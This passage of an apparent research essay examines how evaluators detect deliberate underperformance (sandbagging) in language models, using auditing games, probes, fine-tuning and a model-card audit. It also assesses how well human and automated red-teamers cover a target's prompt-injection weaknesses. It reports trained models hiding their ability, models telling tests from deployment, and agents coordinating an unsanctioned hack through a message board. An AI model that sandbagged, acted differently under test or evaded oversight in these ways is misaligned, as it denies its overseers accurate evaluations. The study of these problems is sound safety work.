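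Reading transcripts had helped in the trial game because one sandbagger made obviously intentional mistakes. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to match the word probabilities of a weaker model. The blue team found Yew suspicious, even though it was a copy of their small trusted reference model, with extra layers added that did nothing.

Prompting also misled the team. They gave the models worked examples and tried 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses. Many of these prompts helped honest models as much as sandbaggers, and Cedar improved less than the trusted reference. An automated search for better instructions, like the one Anthropic ran for its September system card, might therefore barely change a sandbagger's score.

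Deception probes were more useful. The blue team had trained them to distinguish a model playing an honest character from one playing a dishonest character. They gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and didn't work on Oak. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the readings for Cedar.

The blue team exposed Cedar's sandbagging through training. They took a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task, fine-tuned Cedar on it many times over, and kept the version that scored highest. This always raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with the password. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues found that one example from a task was enough to restore every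 sandbagger's full performance on that task.

The results also show that a large improvement after training isn't proof of sandbagging. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain must have come from something else, such as learning how to use the tools. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it.

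Training on examples from other tasks was less reliable. When the blue team fine-tuned Cedar on a science question, its scores on hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe also rose. The same approach failed on Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. A selective sandbagger could do well on ordinary programming tasks and still hold back when planning an attack.

In the auditing games, training the models to stop refusing didn't undo the sandbagging at all. Refusals dropped almost to zero, but the sandbaggers' scores on other tests generally fell. This suggests that a model can stop refusing and still sandbag, which weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for thinking that Mythos Preview was near its limit on SHADE-Arena, namely that a version without training to avoid harm did no better.

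### How realistic were the sandbaggers?

The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to decide when or how to do it. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might have to reason about this, and that reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. It might also resist attempts to bring out its ability, which there is no reason to expect from a password-locked model. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, their commentary on the results, Taylor and Bloom say their models may have been unrealistically hard to detect or unrealistically easy to elicit.

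The second possibility matters more here because it affects the most encouraging result. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform, and the underperformance persisted through reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered the hidden ability. Researchers had also taught these models to underperform, so it remains unclear whether fine-tuning would work as well on a model that underperformed for its own reasons.

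The games were also too small to estimate how often a method would catch a sandbagger. They had only ten models and one blue team, and both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same Llama model. The researchers tried several of the methods only after they knew which models were sandbagging.

### Checking a released model

For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 850 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. Of these, 500 came from chemical and biological tests of a helpful-only version, 200 from cybersecurity tests of the final model, and 150 from AI research tasks with a nearly final version. A model graded each transcript on a ten-point scale for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness, and 18 scored above 1.

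In 16 of the 18 cases, Opus 5 had found a way to get more points from the grader but decided not to use it, for instance because it considered this cheating. In another, it chose not to mention some limitations of its answer. In the last, it said it would produce an answer one way and then used another. Anthropic generally saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

Anthropic calls this audit lightweight. It relied on reading transcripts, a method that had failed to expose Cedar. But the red team had trained Cedar to leave no trace, and Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without such training. The audit is therefore decent evidence that Opus 5 wasn't sandbagging in an obvious way on those tests. However, the transcripts didn't come from SHADE-Arena or LinuxArena, where the model has to devise an attack and hide it.

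### Attacks have no answer key

All the tests in the auditing games had clear right answers, which attack writing lacks. A judge can check whether an attack worked, but if it failed, nobody can look up whether a better attack existed or whether the model could have written it. Where good examples aren't available, Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning, as long as testers can judge the results reliably. Otherwise, testers have to hope that training on other tasks carries over, which it didn't for Oak.

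Ryd and colleagues tested a situation closer to this one, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. They trained a model to give plausible wrong answers to math, science and programming questions, then tried to recover its ability using only ten verified answers and supervision from much weaker models. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, often because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weak supervisor. Fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's answers, followed by reinforcement learning, recovered 88–99% of the model's full performance.

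That success depended on the model not knowing when it was in training. When the researchers gave it the ability to tell, and used the weakest supervisor, the share recovered fell from 88% to 36% in math and from 99% to 60% in science. They could measure the drop because they had the correct answers to check against. Testers trying to bring out a model's best attacks have no such answers, so they wouldn't know how much of its ability they had recovered.

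For attack-writing, refusal is therefore the only possibility that current methods can largely rule out. Testers can see complete refusals in the transcripts and measure how much these lowered the score by running a helpful-only version of the model. Partial refusals take more careful reading to find. Testers can't rule out that the model recognizes the test, because recent models can tell tests from deployment when asked. More realistic scenarios would help show whether this recognition affects the attacks, but not when the instructions themselves make it clear that the task is a test.

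Testers also can't rule out deliberate underperformance, but they can sometimes limit how large it could be. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of OpenAI's prompt injection scenarios, so even if it was holding back, it could have scored at most 16 percentage points higher on that test. Models' scores on long sabotage tasks have been too low to provide a similar limit, and a low score can come from a model that can't do better or from one that chooses not to.

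## What do people find that models miss, and the reverse?

An attacker can break every scenario in a test by exploiting the same weakness each time, and success rates per attempt or per scenario don't show this. Coverage is a separate measure, defined as the share of a target's kinds of weakness that an attacker exposes at least once.

Suppose a target has five kinds of weakness, and two attackers each make 20 attempts at every kind. The table gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

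| Kind of weakness | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 25% |
| 3 | 85% | 20% |
| 4 | 0% | 15% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 54% | 20% |

A's average is almost three times B's, but A will never expose kinds 4 and 5. B has about an 83% chance of exposing all five. Even for kind 5, B has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20). If kind 5 is the weakness that lets an agent switch off its monitor, a developer who relies only on A will miss it.

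In social-engineering tests by He and colleagues, plain deception worked on GPT-5.4 in 18.1% of cases on the Chinese tasks and on Claude Opus 4.6 in 35.0%. When the attacker added prompt injection, the rate rose to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and fell to 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. A red team that tried only deception would have judged GPT-5.4 the safer model and missed its greater weakness to the combined attack.

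### Mode collapse and transfer between targets

Mode collapse is a generator's tendency to produce the same few kinds of output. Training an attacker on success alone encourages this, because repeating a trick that works earns the same reward as finding a new one. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist prompt injection, gives mode collapse as a likely reason that trained attackers' coverage stops growing.

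Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing in three training runs. In each run, an attacking model learned to get harmful answers from a smaller model, which was itself learning to refuse. A sentence encoder converted each attack into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Tava then averaged the distances between attacks on the same harmful request:

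share of diversity kept = average distance after training / average distance before training

By the final check the share had fallen by 37–39%, to between 0.61 and 0.63, so the trained attackers were using a narrower range of attacks. But they could achieve more goals than before. Their first attempt worked on 58–85% of requests, up from at most 4%, and with eight attempts they succeeded on all 26 test requests, up from 15–23% of them.

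The true loss of diversity may be smaller. The trained attackers wrote longer texts, which the encoder tends to place closer together, and comparing only attacks of similar length lowered the estimated loss to 28–32%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which can make a finding seem more certain than it is. In two of the runs, diversity rose well above its starting level before it fell, so testers might get more variety by saving attacks from several stages of training than by relying on the final attacker.

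In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the defender only delayed the loss of attacker diversity, even though a defender that keeps learning ought to discourage repetition. By the 24th iteration, the results with and without updates had converged.

Training against several defenders seems to help more. In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained attackers against a single defender, and the attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Adding many defenders reduced this problem, especially when the defenders resisted different kinds of attack, because an attacker then had to look for each defender's weaknesses.

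To demonstrate this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the team infers that GPT-Red had tailored them to each target. This is good evidence that the attacks vary between targets, but weaker evidence of coverage, because an attacker could use a different trick on each defender and still miss most of each defender's weaknesses. The team also reports strong diversity within single scenarios, based on reading the attacks, but gives no count.

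### What does a diversity score count?

Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) present *SIRAJ*, a system for red-teaming AI agents. It lists specific harms that an agent could do with its tools, writes test cases for each harm, and revises the cases that the agent resists. They applied it to 16 agents, with four categories of risk for each. They also counted the distinct sequences of tool calls that their test cases were meant to trigger.

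| How the test cases were written | Cases per agent and category | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed benchmark | About 7 | 5.8 |
| Independently, in one step | 30 | 15.6 |
| From a list of harms, independently | 30 | 18.3 |
| From a list of harms, with earlier cases in view | 30 | 28.4 |

The rise from 5.8 to 28.4 mostly reflects the number of cases. A random sample of SIRAJ's cases the same size as the benchmark averaged 6.6. The rise from 15.6 to 28.4 is more informative because the number of cases stayed the same. Most of that second rise came from showing the model its earlier cases and asking for something different, which requires no training. A model that repeats itself across independent attempts may therefore be able to produce more varied cases than those attempts suggest.

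The number of distinct tool-call sequences can differ from the number of distinct weaknesses. One deception counts as two sequences if it makes an agent leak bank details by email and later in a social media post, while two unrelated deceptions count as one if both end in the same email. The measure also counts planned sequences, which the agent may not complete. When Zhou and colleagues examined successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, the agent had carried out the whole planned sequence in 63.5% of them.

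Text similarity has the opposite fault of counting a reworded idea as a new one. *PIPETTE* reports that attackers trained with a diversity bonus can earn it by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of a separate set of unseen attacks levels off. A text measure can also miss real differences in strategy. Two of Tava's runs kept the same share of diversity, 0.63, but late in training the leading family of tactics accounted for 79% of successes in one run and only 32% in the other. This contrast is approximate because an automatic classifier assigned the families and nobody checked its labels by hand.

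*Active Attacks* (2025) comes closer to measuring coverage by sorting attacks into 11 hazard categories. Examples from earlier training methods fell into one category, while the paper's method reached six. But the categories describe the harm an attack causes, and a single weakness might lead to all six.

I know of no study that has counted the distinct weaknesses people and models each found in the same target, so any evidence that one finds what the other misses is less direct.

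### What people add

People can redefine the problem they are given. For example, they may notice that an agent has gained access to a new kind of file, or that a harm nobody listed has become possible. The prompt injection arena gave them little chance to do this because its scenarios were fixed.

Automated attackers depend heavily on what people have already described. The attacker in SIRAJ chooses from 13 strategies compiled from earlier research, plus an open option for anything else. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, warn that a model rewarded by an ordinary safety classifier might learn to provoke only profanity, even if the classifier recognizes many other harms. They instead trained attackers on a range of stated goals, and these attackers did better than the untrained model on goals absent from training. That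 suggests a model can pursue an unfamiliar goal once someone has stated it, but people still chose the goals.

Skills learned through practice also don't fully carry over to new settings. After training, Zhou and colleagues' small attacker generally matched or beat DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model whose attacks it had learned from. It fell behind only on agents whose tools were all new to it. GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations of several turns, and jailbreaks, so human testers may be especially useful there.

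Local knowledge also matters. He et al. designed their Chinese and English tasks separately, using the institutions and social norms of each setting. Workplace attacks succeeded in 31.7% of cases in Chinese and 65.0% in English. The tasks differed as well as the language, so culture may not explain the whole gap. Still, a planner who knew only one setting could badly misjudge the other. Models are trained on a lot of text about both cultures, so this supports using well-informed planners more than it supports using human ones.

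People can also keep repeating one approach, as did the arena participant with 63 nearly identical successes. A contest that pays for successes gives people much the same incentive to repeat themselves as a training reward gives a model.

### What models add

Models can write many more attacks than people can. Tava's three attackers wrote 110,592 during training, enough to find weaknesses that show up only once in thousands of attempts. But more attempts add little coverage if they all resemble one another.

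Models can also adapt closely to one target. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving DeepSeek-R1 three attempts to rewrite each case that an agent had refused:

| What the attacker could see | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier attempts | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Its own failed attempts | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Its failed attempts and the agent's actions | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

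Every row allowed three attempts, so the gains came from better information. A person could use the same feedback, but would find it tedious to study thousands of failures. The researchers' own trained attacker had practiced with only three rounds, but it kept improving over further rounds.

Models have also found at least one new class of attack. GPT-Red discovered one that Wallace and colleagues describe as independently novel at the time, although other researchers found it around the same time. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. A red team that hadn't thought of this class could have missed a very large weakness in GPT-5.1.

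METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face in July 2026. The hack is evidence that models can devise attacks nobody asked for.

After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted the replayed human attacks, so GPT-Red's attacks may also cover much of what people try. GPT-5.6's other safety training may have helped too.

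### What does variety cost?

Human planning is slow when each plan needs research. SEA's 320 tasks took about an hour each, or roughly eight 40-hour weeks in total. He et al. give this slow pace as their reason for having a model write the training tasks, while they kept the human-written ones for evaluation.

Contests can look much cheaper if you count only the prizes. The arena awarded $40,000 in prizes and received 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.60 per attack. That figure excludes the organizers' costs and the participants' mostly unpaid time, and many of the attacks were near copies.

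Automated attacks cost little per attempt but may require a large upfront investment. OpenAI hasn't said what GPT-Red cost to train. Zhou and colleagues show how training can make each later attempt cheaper. Against GPT-5-mini, their small attacker wrote about 3,300 tokens (word fragments) per test case, a third of what DeepSeek-R1 wrote, and each token cost less because the model is far smaller.

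If a model costs F to set up and m per attack, and a person costs h per attack, the model becomes cheaper after this many attacks:

n = F / (h − m)

With invented figures of $50,000 to set up the model, $1 per model attack and $100 per human attack, the two methods cost the same at about 505 attacks. People would be cheaper for a set the size of SEA, and the model for large-scale training data.

Developers should care more about the cost of each new kind of weakness. Suppose a model's first 10,000 attacks cost $10,000 to run and expose two kinds. If the model then keeps repeating those two, spending another $10,000 on it exposes nothing new. Paying a person $6,000 to find a third kind is then better value, even though the first two cost only $5,000 each.

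### Combining people and models

When people and models write attacks together, people usually supply varied starting ideas, and a model develops each one, tries it on the target and revises it, as in *Better Attacks for Better Monitors*. Zhou and colleagues gave their case-writing model a few hand-picked examples. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red responds well to examples or general guidance about strategy, so testers could direct it toward neglected areas.

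This partly solves mode collapse, because the model doesn't have to find every starting point itself. Testers can also reserve part of the query budget for each idea, so that they still test the others after an early success with one. In the five-weakness example, people might supply B's range of ideas, and refinement might raise each one's success rate toward A's level.

Refinement can undo the variety, however, if it rewards only success, because different ideas may gradually turn into the same reliable trick. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each revision to keep the original harm and sequence of tool calls, and by rewarding the attacker for doing so. After refinement, an average of 94% of the sequences were still distinct. Given those rules, the figure shows that refinement preserved the variety of the starting cases, not that it added any.

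*PIPETTE* instead keeps a running list of known strategies and rewards attacks that the list doesn't cover. The list has to grow, or the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it indefinitely. It also has to keep old entries, or the attacker could return to earlier strategies.

Neither method helps much with a weakness that is missing from the starting ideas and too hard for the model to find by chance. If nobody thinks of the fifth kind of weakness, refining attacks on the other four may never reach it. Testers can reduce this risk by recruiting people with different expertise and letting the model add its own starting ideas.
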